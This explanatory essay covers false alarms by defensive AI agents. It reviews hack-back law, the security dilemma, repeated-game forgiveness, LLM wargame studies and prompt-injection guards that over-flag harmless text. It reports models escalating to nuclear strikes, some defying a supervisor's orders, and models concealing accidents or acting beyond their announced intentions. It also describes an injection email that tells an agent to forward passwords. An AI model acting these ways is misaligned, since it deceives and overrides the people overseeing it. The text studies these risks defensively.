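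Attackers can also forge the agent's other evidence. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who add, delay or replay log entries to make harmless activity look malicious. They assume that at least one data source remains trustworthy. A gate helps against such attackers only if it relies on evidence they cannot change, so a second check of the same forged logs would add little.

Owners can limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before the agent blocks an essential partner, and by having the agent block access only to the service under attack. Blocks should also expire automatically. If a burst of forged traffic triggers a ten-minute block instead of a one-day block, the innocent party loses access for 1/144 as long. The attacker can keep sending forged traffic, but the repeated blocks give staff more chances to notice.

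### Acting outside the network

The strongest response is to hack back by entering or disabling someone else's computer. Hacking back usually means acting on another party's network. Lawfare distinguishes it from the defensive work that companies lawfully do on their own networks, such as monitoring traffic and blocking any that is malicious.

An agent can block traffic knowing only that it is harmful, but to hack back it also needs to know who is responsible (the problem of attribution). Schneier (2026) points out in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that the computer that sent the attack may be controlled by another computer. Its owner may therefore be a victim too. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that some traffic is an attack, but only 30% of such attacks come from a computer the attacker owns. If the agent disables the source, it has a 27% chance of hitting the attacker's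 own computer. In most other cases, it damages another victim's computer.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The law firm Buchalter (2026) wrote in April that Congress had not given companies a general right to pursue attackers, although defence contractors could do some cyber work for the government. Lawfare warns that employees could face prison if their company breaks the law by pursuing attackers.

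In March 2026, the White House published a strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. Officials then denied planning to let companies carry out cyberattacks for the government, according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber ‘letters of marque’ speculation*. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the rules on hacking back had not changed and named misattribution, collateral damage and escalation as significant risks.

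On 12 August, however, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme that lets private companies respond to hackers with offensive operations on behalf of victims, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Gizmodo reports that participating firms must put up $1 million, which they may lose if they break their contract, and that the programme's overseers will write procedures for reviewing operations. The risk of losing the money gives firms a reason to be careful, but disabling a hospital's server by mistake could do far more than $1 million of damage.

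The programme does not make hacking back a sensible automatic response for the online shop. The shop's agent can still collect evidence, set up decoys and pass what it finds to the authorities. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, Drew Bagley, a lawyer at the security company CrowdStrike, argued similarly for active defence and warned that unrestricted hacking back would have many unintended consequences. Gizmodo describes "active defense" as a vague term for measures such as honeypots (decoys that attract intruders) and court orders against hackers' infrastructure.

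### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

A state that correctly identifies an intruder may still misjudge the intruder's purpose, as Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). States sometimes break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, such as finding out what attacks a rival is preparing. They may also break in long before a crisis, because gaining access takes time and they might need it later.

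A state that discovers an intrusion in its networks must judge the intruder's intent, which is harder than judging the intent behind a benign probe. Access that lets an intruder watch a network can often help the intruder damage it later. The victim can't verify that the intruder intends only to watch, and a wrong guess could leave its power grid or armed forces exposed. Buchanan argues that the victim is therefore likely to see a defensive intrusion as preparation for an attack. The victim may then break into the intruder's networks to protect itself, which looks equally threatening to the intruder.

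Other scholars doubt that such fears often lead to serious escalation. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, 2019) argues that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict because they take long preparation, have uncertain effects and usually do limited damage. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. States also expect one another to spy, which gives them a less alarming explanation for many intrusions.

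These objections weaken the prediction of escalation more than the claim that defenders misjudge an intruder's purpose. A government can believe that an intruder is preparing an attack and still decide not to retaliate, partly because officials have time to investigate and choose a limited response. An agent permitted to hack back automatically could act before they do. Decoys and logs on the defender's own network avoid much of this problem because they gather evidence about intruders without entering anyone else's systems.

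## How a false alarm grows into a conflict

Buchanan's argument about network intrusions builds on the security dilemma, an older idea that explains how two sides that only want to be safe can end up fighting. A false alarm can start that process.

### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe, because they cannot be sure it will never use the weapons against them. They may arm in response, which gives the first state a better reason to be afraid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this the key to understanding why states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

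The same thing can happen between the fuel depot and a neighbour. Suppose the depot's agent mistakes a quarry company's survey drone for an attacker and jams its control link, causing it to crash. The quarry buys a replacement that resists jamming and sends up a second drone to watch the jammer. The depot's agent now sees one drone it cannot stop and another studying its defences. Both look more like attackers than the original drone did, but the quarry sent them in response to the agent's false alarm.

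In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma is less severe when defence has an advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Geography and technology influence both conditions, and the presence or absence of each gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
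| Defensive and offensive preparations look alike | The most dangerous case: arming alarms the neighbours, and waiting is risky | Arming alarms the neighbours, but both sides can be safe at once |
| They look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor may still succeed | The safest case |

A floodlight or a fence belongs in the bottom row, since neither can hurt a neighbour. The depot's jammer belongs in the top row because it could also bring down drones that never came near the fence. The kind of defensive network intrusion that Buchanan describes also belongs in the top row.

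### When firmness provokes and when restraint invites attack

In the spiral model, such a conflict grows when one state takes a defensive step and its rival, which cannot see the motive, responds to what looks like a threat. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes everyone else knows this too, so it takes the response as proof of hostility. It becomes firmer, expecting the rival to back down. The rival reasons the same way, and each side keeps getting firmer in response to the other.

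Jervis set out this model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, along with a competing account of how wars begin, now often called the deterrence model. In the deterrence model, the other side really is aggressive. A state makes concessions or ignores a provocation to satisfy the aggressor, but the aggressor concludes that the state is weak and demands more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, misperception is central to both models. In each, a state wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. Common examples are the outbreak of the First World War for the spiral model and the appeasement of Nazi Germany for the deterrence model.

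The models imply opposite responses to an ambiguous act. A firm response may stop an aggressor, but it will provoke a frightened neighbour. Restraint calms the neighbour and encourages the aggressor. A defender seldom knows which it faces, so it has to weigh the probability and harm of each error, as it does when setting an alarm threshold. It can also look for measures that suit both cases. A strong roof over the depot's fuel tanks, for example, gives an attacker less to gain without posing a new threat to the quarry.

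Restraint can also start a spiral. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes describes a state that bullies a rival because it thinks the rival is too cowardly to respond. The bully knows it is doing harm, and a firm response proves that the rival is not a coward. Neither side has this information in an ordinary spiral, so spirals that start with bullying tend to develop more slowly or not at all.

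### A repeated game with misread moves

A simple game shows how quickly misreadings can destroy a peaceful relationship. The same two players meet in every round, and each chooses to be peaceful or hostile. The table shows the points a player earns.

| The player's move | Other player is peaceful | Other player is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 3 | 0 |
| Hostile | 5 | 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, a hostile move earns more whatever the other player does, yet two hostile players get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get if both played peacefully. Repetition changes the incentives because players can punish each other later. If both start peacefully and then copy the other's last move, a strategy called tit for tat, they stay at peace indefinitely as long as they always read moves correctly.

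Suppose each player misreads a peaceful move as hostile with probability a. If player A misreads B in the first round, A is hostile in the second. B copies that in the third round, A copies B in the fourth, and they continue to take turns attacking. A second misreading during this alternation can leave both hostile in every round.

Let pₙ be the probability that a player is peaceful after n rounds. The player is peaceful in the next round only if the other player was peaceful and the player read that correctly, so

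pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₙ, which gives pₙ = (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a is 1%, this probability halves in about 69 rounds. It eventually falls to zero, because the players keep copying each hostile move back and forth, and misreadings can add hostile moves but never remove them. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only delays the halving to about 693 rounds. Two governments that respond once a day would take about ten weeks to reach 69 rounds, while two automated agents that respond once a second would take just over a minute.

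If players also mistake hostile moves for peaceful ones, and do so equally often, each ends up peaceful half the time. Per Molander showed in 1985 that when two players copy each other, even very rare errors eventually reduce their scores to what they would get by moving at random. He also showed that some generosity largely solves the problem.

Suppose that each player forgives a perceived attack with probability g. A player is then peaceful if it is in a forgiving mood, or if it is not but correctly reads a peaceful move:

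pₙ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)(1 − a)pₙ.

In the long run pₙ stops changing, so both sides of the equation contain the same p, and

p = g / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − a)].

With g at one third and a at 1%, players are peaceful in about 98% of rounds. A misreading can still start a feud, but the feud now has a one-in-three chance of ending in each round, so it lasts three rounds on average.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | No forgiveness | Forgive 10% | Forgive a third |
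|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| 20% | 0% | 36% | 71% |

The table gives the long-run share of peaceful moves. Forgiveness prevents most of the hostility when errors are rare. But an agent whose overbroad threat category makes it misread a fifth of peaceful moves would be hostile in more than a quarter of rounds, even if both sides forgave a third of what they saw as attacks.

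Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar result in 1992 by simulating how competing strategies evolve in a game with errors. Strict copying helped drive out the hostile strategies. A more generous version, which forgave about a third of hostile moves, then replaced it.

### When forgiveness is exploited

One third is no accident. With these payoffs, it is about the most that a player can forgive before attacks become profitable. A player who attacks a peaceful opponent earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the attacker then returns to peace, the opponent retaliates with probability 1 − g, and each retaliation costs the attacker 3 points. Attacking therefore pays when

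2 > 3(1 − g), or g > 1/3.

If the opponent forgives 40% of attacks, for example, a player who attacks every other round averages 3.1 points, slightly more than the 3 points for permanent peace. Above 50%, even attacking every round scores higher than permanent peace. Misreadings lower the limit slightly, because they also lead to punishment for some players who stayed peaceful.

The safe level of forgiveness depends on how much an attacker gains. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only half a point more than peace, players could forgive up to five attacks in six. This agrees with Jervis, who argued that cooperation is more likely when exploiting others gains little and being exploited does little harm. For the online shop, good backups and quick recovery limit the damage from an attack and let its agent overlook more doubtful events without inviting new attacks.

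Forgiveness is riskier when the game is about to end, because an opponent who knows which round is last can't be punished for attacking then, and so has a reason to. The case for forgiveness also fails if one attack can destroy the defender, who could then never retaliate.

A player that knows its own hostile move was a mistake can end the feud at once by accepting one retaliation without answering it, which works better than forgiving at random. A player that retaliates because it misread a move doesn't know its retaliation was a mistake, but the other player does. A defensive agent should therefore tell the other side what it thinks happened. Without an explanation such as "We blocked your server because it scanned our network at 02:10," an innocent owner has a grievance but no specific claim to correct.

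### The first wargames with language models

Real opponents have more than two moves and can retaliate harder than they were hit. Researchers have studied this by having language models play the leaders of rival states.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight agents, all running on the same model, in charge of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each agent wrote private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from 2023, running each ten times in three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

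"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action in its simulated wargames as 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation. A peace offer scored −2, a show of strength 4 and a nuclear strike 60. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks in any scenario. Even with no initial incident, GPT-3.5's average daily score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict these jumps.

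All the models also built up their armed forces. In one run, a nation called Purple had just acquired nuclear weapons when GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, launched a nuclear attack on it "to neutralize their nuclear threat". Purple's attempt to become safer had made it a target, as in the security dilemma.

The score combines how severe the actions were with how many there were. With no initial incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, although GPT-4 took no violent action and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the agents could come into conflict without misreading anyone. They learned what the others had done, and some had instructions to challenge the existing order.

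Newer models have produced similar results. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2025, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the wargame by Rivera and colleagues to study other military behaviour, so it does not test their findings on escalation.

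*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. The first version of the paper covered 107 national-security experts, and a later one covered 214 in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president and first set the rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of what they had recommended, and it misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The teams then had to decide what to do next.

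Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 matched how often the experts chose an action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Among teams that had chosen de-escalatory actions before the misfire, 65% of human teams chose aggressive ones after it, compared with 73% of GPT-4's simulated teams and 86% of GPT-4o's. With so few human teams, the gap between people and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. Because every team faced the misfire, the study cannot show how much of the later aggression the misfire caused.

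The models' answers also depended on the instructions in unexpected ways. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the instructions included the president's stated priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. But describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's answers.

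### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, which describes a more detailed experiment. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

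On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. The simulation revealed both sides' moves at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

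The results should be interpreted in light of the scoring, which moved territory towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap. A side that gained enough territory won outright. A player that held back while its opponent escalated therefore lost ground. These rules are closer to the deterrence model, in which restraint invites attack, than to a world in which both sides would be safe if they stopped escalating.

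At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Nuclear moves didn't usually make opponents back down either. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and preparations as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, the rate was 18% in Payne's main analysis and 4 in 28, or 14%, in an appendix. *Shall we play a game?*, a short summary by Payne (2026), applies the 25% to tactical use alone. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear moves. If that rate was also about 25%, the nuclear moves made no difference,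 but if it was 5%, they deterred opponents quite well.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The chance was greatest when the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, while the opponent saw just the more extreme action.

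The 46 accidents were spread over 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side about them, but none did. Some tried to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini decided that its opponent must now think it reckless, and planned to use that reputation to secure its gains.

The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

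But the inference was not always unreasonable. Suppose that accidents affect 10% of an opponent's nuclear-level moves, and that in 60% of the rest it deliberately does more than it announced. If its action exceeds its announcement, the chance that this was an accident is only

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 16%.

Claude was that kind of opponent, and at higher levels of escalation its actions exceeded its announcements 60% to 70% of the time. For an opponent that deliberately exceeded its announcements in only 5% of cases, the same calculation gives a 69% chance of an accident. A reputation for honesty therefore helps anyone who may need to convince others that an attack was a mistake.

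The design does not isolate the effect of a misread accident on a conflict. Accidents could happen only after a model had chosen a nuclear-level action, so they were more common in games that were escalating anyway. Payne reports how opponents described accidents, but not whether the games escalated further than they would have without the accidents.

The two most dramatic accidents cannot settle the question either, because both happened on the last turn of their games, when no opponent could respond. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and multiple tactical strikes in the other, and each time an accident escalated its choice to strategic nuclear war. These cases show that an agent may do far more harm than it intended, which is a different problem from a spiral.

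A better test would be to save a game just before each accident and continue it in three ways: with the action the model had chosen, with the accidental one, and with the accidental one followed by an honest explanation. Comparing the first two versions would show how much an accident escalates the conflict, and comparing the last two would show whether admitting it helps. Researchers would need to run each version many times, because the models can respond differently to the same situation.

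### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The results against other models differed sharply.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it used them in only 17% of games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and typically went at least as far as threatening to destroy cities. Its reasoning on the last turn of one game included the line "there is no future turn to recover". The end of a repeated game can encourage attack because a losing player has nothing left to protect by staying peaceful.

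The games with a deadline also used different scenarios, some of which came close to recommending nuclear weapons. In one, the players read that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. In another, they read a reminder of the taboo against nuclear weapons, but also that they must consider all options when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario where the simulation did not enforce the deadline. This supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

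The first-strike scenario also led to the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, which Gemini made on the fourth turn, reasoning that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Jervis described this danger among human leaders, who may come to see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the destruction. In another game with the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that its intelligence about the enemy had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent.

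### Models that saw too little danger

Payne compared each model's predictions with what its opponent did next. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by an average of 43 points on his scale. Claude was nearly unbiased, overestimating by 6 points, and Gemini overestimated by 55. These mixed results do not support the idea that AI agents in general see threats everywhere.

GPT-5.2 was more likely to miss a real threat than to raise a false alarm. It kept predicting restraint from opponents that repeatedly escalated, and it lost every open-ended game against another model. When it played itself, neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran to the 40-turn limit. Forgiving players in the repeated game likewise do well with each other and badly against anyone willing to exploit them.

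Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to be harmless may have made it less likely to escalate, though he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, such training may only make a model slower to act on what it classifies as a threat, and developers cannot assume that it also teaches the model to identify threats accurately.

On average, Gemini expected more aggression than it met. This fits the spiral model better, because an agent with that bias will often respond too strongly. Payne thinks the bias may explain some of Gemini's aggressive play. But an average can hide serious errors in the other direction. On the last turn of one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched strikes that an accident escalated into strategic nuclear war. Correcting only for Gemini's average bias would have made that mistake worse.

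These profiles are unlikely to describe today's systems, because they come from only 21 games and three models that newer versions have since replaced. The games still show that models can err in opposite directions in the same crisis, and that one model's behaviour can change completely with the scenario.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* whether ordinary users could make models escalate less without retraining them. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, using the scenario with no initial incident. They chose this model partly because it had little safety training, which they expected to make escalation harder to control.

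The researchers changed either the temperature or the prompt and ran ten simulations of each version. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a low temperature makes its answers more predictable. The prompt changes added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
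| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to plan for unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The lowest temperature and the de-escalation prompt each reduced violent actions by more than 80%. The de-escalation prompt, which told the model what to think about before acting, also eliminated nuclear actions. The summary of research gave the model general facts about escalation and had little effect, even though it included a warning that adversaries might misinterpret military moves.

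Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also conclude that the alarm over earlier studies was partly a response to models that researchers had used without careful prompts or settings. They argue that governments will use these models anyway, so research should focus on how to configure them.

The results support the claim that configuration matters, but are too narrow to show that restrictions are premature. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version, though more slowly. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it. The researchers tested one small model in one scenario, and they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals or could protect themselves. A prompt that always favours de-escalation could make a model play as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended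 games. A fairer test would include some opponents that exploit restraint and others that are merely frightened, to see whether the model responds differently to each.

A low temperature reduces the number of rare, extreme choices a model makes, but if its most likely response to a false alarm is to retaliate, a low temperature will make it retaliate more reliably.

Newer evidence confirms that chance plays a large part in these decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese.

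In some versions, the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. The two sentences always appeared together, so either could have caused the increase. Each scenario was also a single question with no opponent to respond, so the benchmark cannot show two sides escalating in response to each other.

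Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times at a temperature of 1, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A developer who tests a crisis scenario once and gets a calm answer could therefore get a nuclear threat from the same model on the next attempt.

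## Training a narrow and calibrated threat judgement

To change a model's learned threat category, a builder would usually start with the training examples, since a new prompt or a lower temperature leaves the category as it was. The builder would then add written policies, which let the owners change the category later without retraining. Rewarding the model for calibrated confidence makes its probabilities more accurate, and a rule for handing over cases that remain doubtful limits the harm they cause.

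### Trigger words mistaken for attacks

Guard models that detect prompt injection show how a learned category becomes too wide. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that an agent reads, such as an email telling the agent to ignore its orders and forward the user's passwords. Words such as "ignore" are far more common in these attacks than in ordinary text, so a guard can score well in training by treating them as proof of an attack. Such a guard would also flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) identifies two more shortcuts, the position of a piece of text and its topic.

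In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure the problem. They looked for words that ranked much higher in attacks than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 113 trigger words. Li and Liu used the language model again to write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

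| Guard | NotInject sentences it let through | Attacks it caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to detect attacks | 86.7% | 79.1% |

NotInject contains no attacks, so a guard that never raised an alarm would score 100% in the first column. Li and Liu's comparison of that column with the 50% that random guessing would score is therefore misleading, and the column is only meaningful alongside the second. PromptGuard caught nearly every attack by flagging nearly everything that resembled one. Llama Guard 3, a general safety guard, let the harmless sentences through but missed most attacks.

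### Contrasting examples

The remedy is to train on harmless examples that contain the misleading cue. Li and Liu found the cues by feeding their own guard every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so each alarm identified a word or fragment that the guard wrongly treated as a sign of one. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged words, added these to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch.

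Retraining the guard from scratch with the new sentences raised the share of NotInject sentences it let through from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks it caught from 76.0% to 77.4%. When the researchers instead gave the existing guard further training on the new sentences, it let through only 68.1% of NotInject sentences.

In an earlier step, the researchers had added attacks in unusual formats, such as tables and log files. This raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0% but cut the NotInject score from 75.2% to 64.3%, because adding attacks without matching harmless examples had widened the category. The fuel depot's owners could make the same mistake by collecting only more recordings of armed drones. They need pairs of recordings, such as an armed drone and a surveyor's drone flying the same path at the same speed.

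InjecGuard's result may overstate how well it works, because the same language model wrote both the training sentences and NotInject, working from similar instructions. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested the guard on harder prompts for six applications, such as travel and shopping assistants. They reworded the attacks to avoid familiar trigger words and put trigger words into the harmless prompts. In five of the six applications, InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of the attacks.

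A guard that still relied on trigger words would produce this reversal, but a fault in the test could also explain part of it. Fmops raised no alarms here, although Li and Liu had found that it flagged almost everything. Kholkar and Ahuja also trained three guards, each on examples from one application. On its own application, each guard missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.1% of harmless prompts, but the three let through only 79% of the NotInject prompts.

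In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found more precisely where contrasting examples stop helping. They trained a detector with and without 419 harmless prompts that used computer security language, then tested both versions on two sets of harmless prompts. One set contained 600 prompts they had written for the purpose, which were much like the added training examples. The other contained 872 security-related prompts from public collections.

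| Harmless prompts | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

Adding more examples of the same kind did not clearly change the second figure. The obvious next step is to train on prompts that resemble the public ones, which Shire and Kim did not try. For a defensive agent, this would mean collecting harmless cases from where it will work. The depot's owners should film the drones that actually pass the fence, because staged flights will reflect the habits of the team staging them.

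Recalibration did not remove any false alarms either, although it halved the detector's calibration error. The false alarms remained because the detector had given 32% of the harmless security prompts a score above 0.9. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on ordinary test data, the lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts was still 23% on average. The detector was confident about the wrong category, like the depot agent that is 99% sure a surveyor's drone is "unregistered".

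*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a newer guard that learns to restore hidden words in a text. It tries this first assuming the text is safe, then assuming it is unsafe, and chooses the label under which it restores the words better. Every word contributes to the verdict, so one alarming word has less influence. LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on NotInject. However, it is a general safety guard, and Llama Guard 3 did almost as well on NotInject while missing most injections, so few false alarms there do not show that a guard can detect injections.

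### Policies that a classifier reads

Retraining takes time, and a definition may need to change within days. Some classifiers therefore read a policy each time they judge a case. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that checks programmers' prompts before they reach the coding agent. The classifier, usually OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, receives the policy file as its instructions and the prompt as the text to judge. It returns a decision and the categories that apply. The owners can change a category by editing the file.

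*AdaGuard* (2026) applies the idea to records of what an agent did. Its policy is a list of labelled rules, and the guard identifies the rules the agent broke. The policy is in the trusted part of the prompt and the record is in a marked, untrusted part, which should make the guard less likely to mistake text in the record for a rule. A mid-sized version classified 89.3% of cases correctly on one test and 71.8% on another.

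The online shop could give such a classifier its rewritten rule, including the line that a refusal or an order to stop is not evidence of an attack. That will work only if the classifier follows the rule even when it conflicts with its training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, the study that found judges slow to use new information, also tested 13 judges with altered safety policies. One policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but about 5% did.

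The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one. The original policy apparently matched what they had already learned, so comparing their verdicts with human labels would not have revealed that they were ignoring it. Owners can check for this by rerunning the same cases without the policy. If hardly any verdicts change, the policy is having little effect.

The judges could follow unfamiliar rules. Most perfectly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, though some, including the Claude models, misjudged 15% to 45% of cases in which the material was dangerous by ordinary standards. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and renamed the two labels "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. A builder could try replacing "attack" and "harmless" with neutral labels too.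 The researchers warn that a judge that adapts more readily is also easier to mislead with false information.

Training may offer a more lasting fix. *SingGuard* (2026) trains its guard on contrasting examples in which the material stays the same but the policy changes, and the correct label changes with it.

### Legitimate requests read as fraud

An agent that treats a legitimate request as fraud has an overbroad threat category, like the one that led a vending-machine agent to accuse its supplier. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025) studied this error in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, using simulated professional messages such as offers of research funding or a job. Some senders were trying to extract personal information, while others made reasonable requests, such as asking for an email address to send documents to.

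Three small classifiers voted on which conversations looked suspicious. If the topic of a suspicious conversation then shifted, a language model judged whether the shift was genuine or fraudulent. The language models tended to label legitimate requests as fraudulent, and they also flagged many legitimate conversations when they were used in place of the classifiers. The small classifiers were trained on only 40 labelled conversations, but they were as accurate as the best of ten language models and performed better on 1,000 further conversations from the same source.

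The wording of the second step may have contributed. The model read that it was an expert in fraud detection and that a shift had been detected, then had to choose between two answers, with no option for an unclear case. But the language models recognised many attacks that the small classifiers missed. Şenol and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at double-checking another system's alarms and more useful where they add information the other system lacks.

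### Scoring honest probabilities

Better examples and policies improve the category, but the agent still has to say how likely an attack is. Builders can train it to do so honestly by scoring its probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

penalty = (q − a)²,

where q is the stated probability of an attack and a is 1 if the case was an attack and 0 if it was not. Suppose the evidence about a drone leaves the depot's agent 20% sure that it is attacking.

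| Stated probability | Penalty if attacking | Penalty if harmless | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
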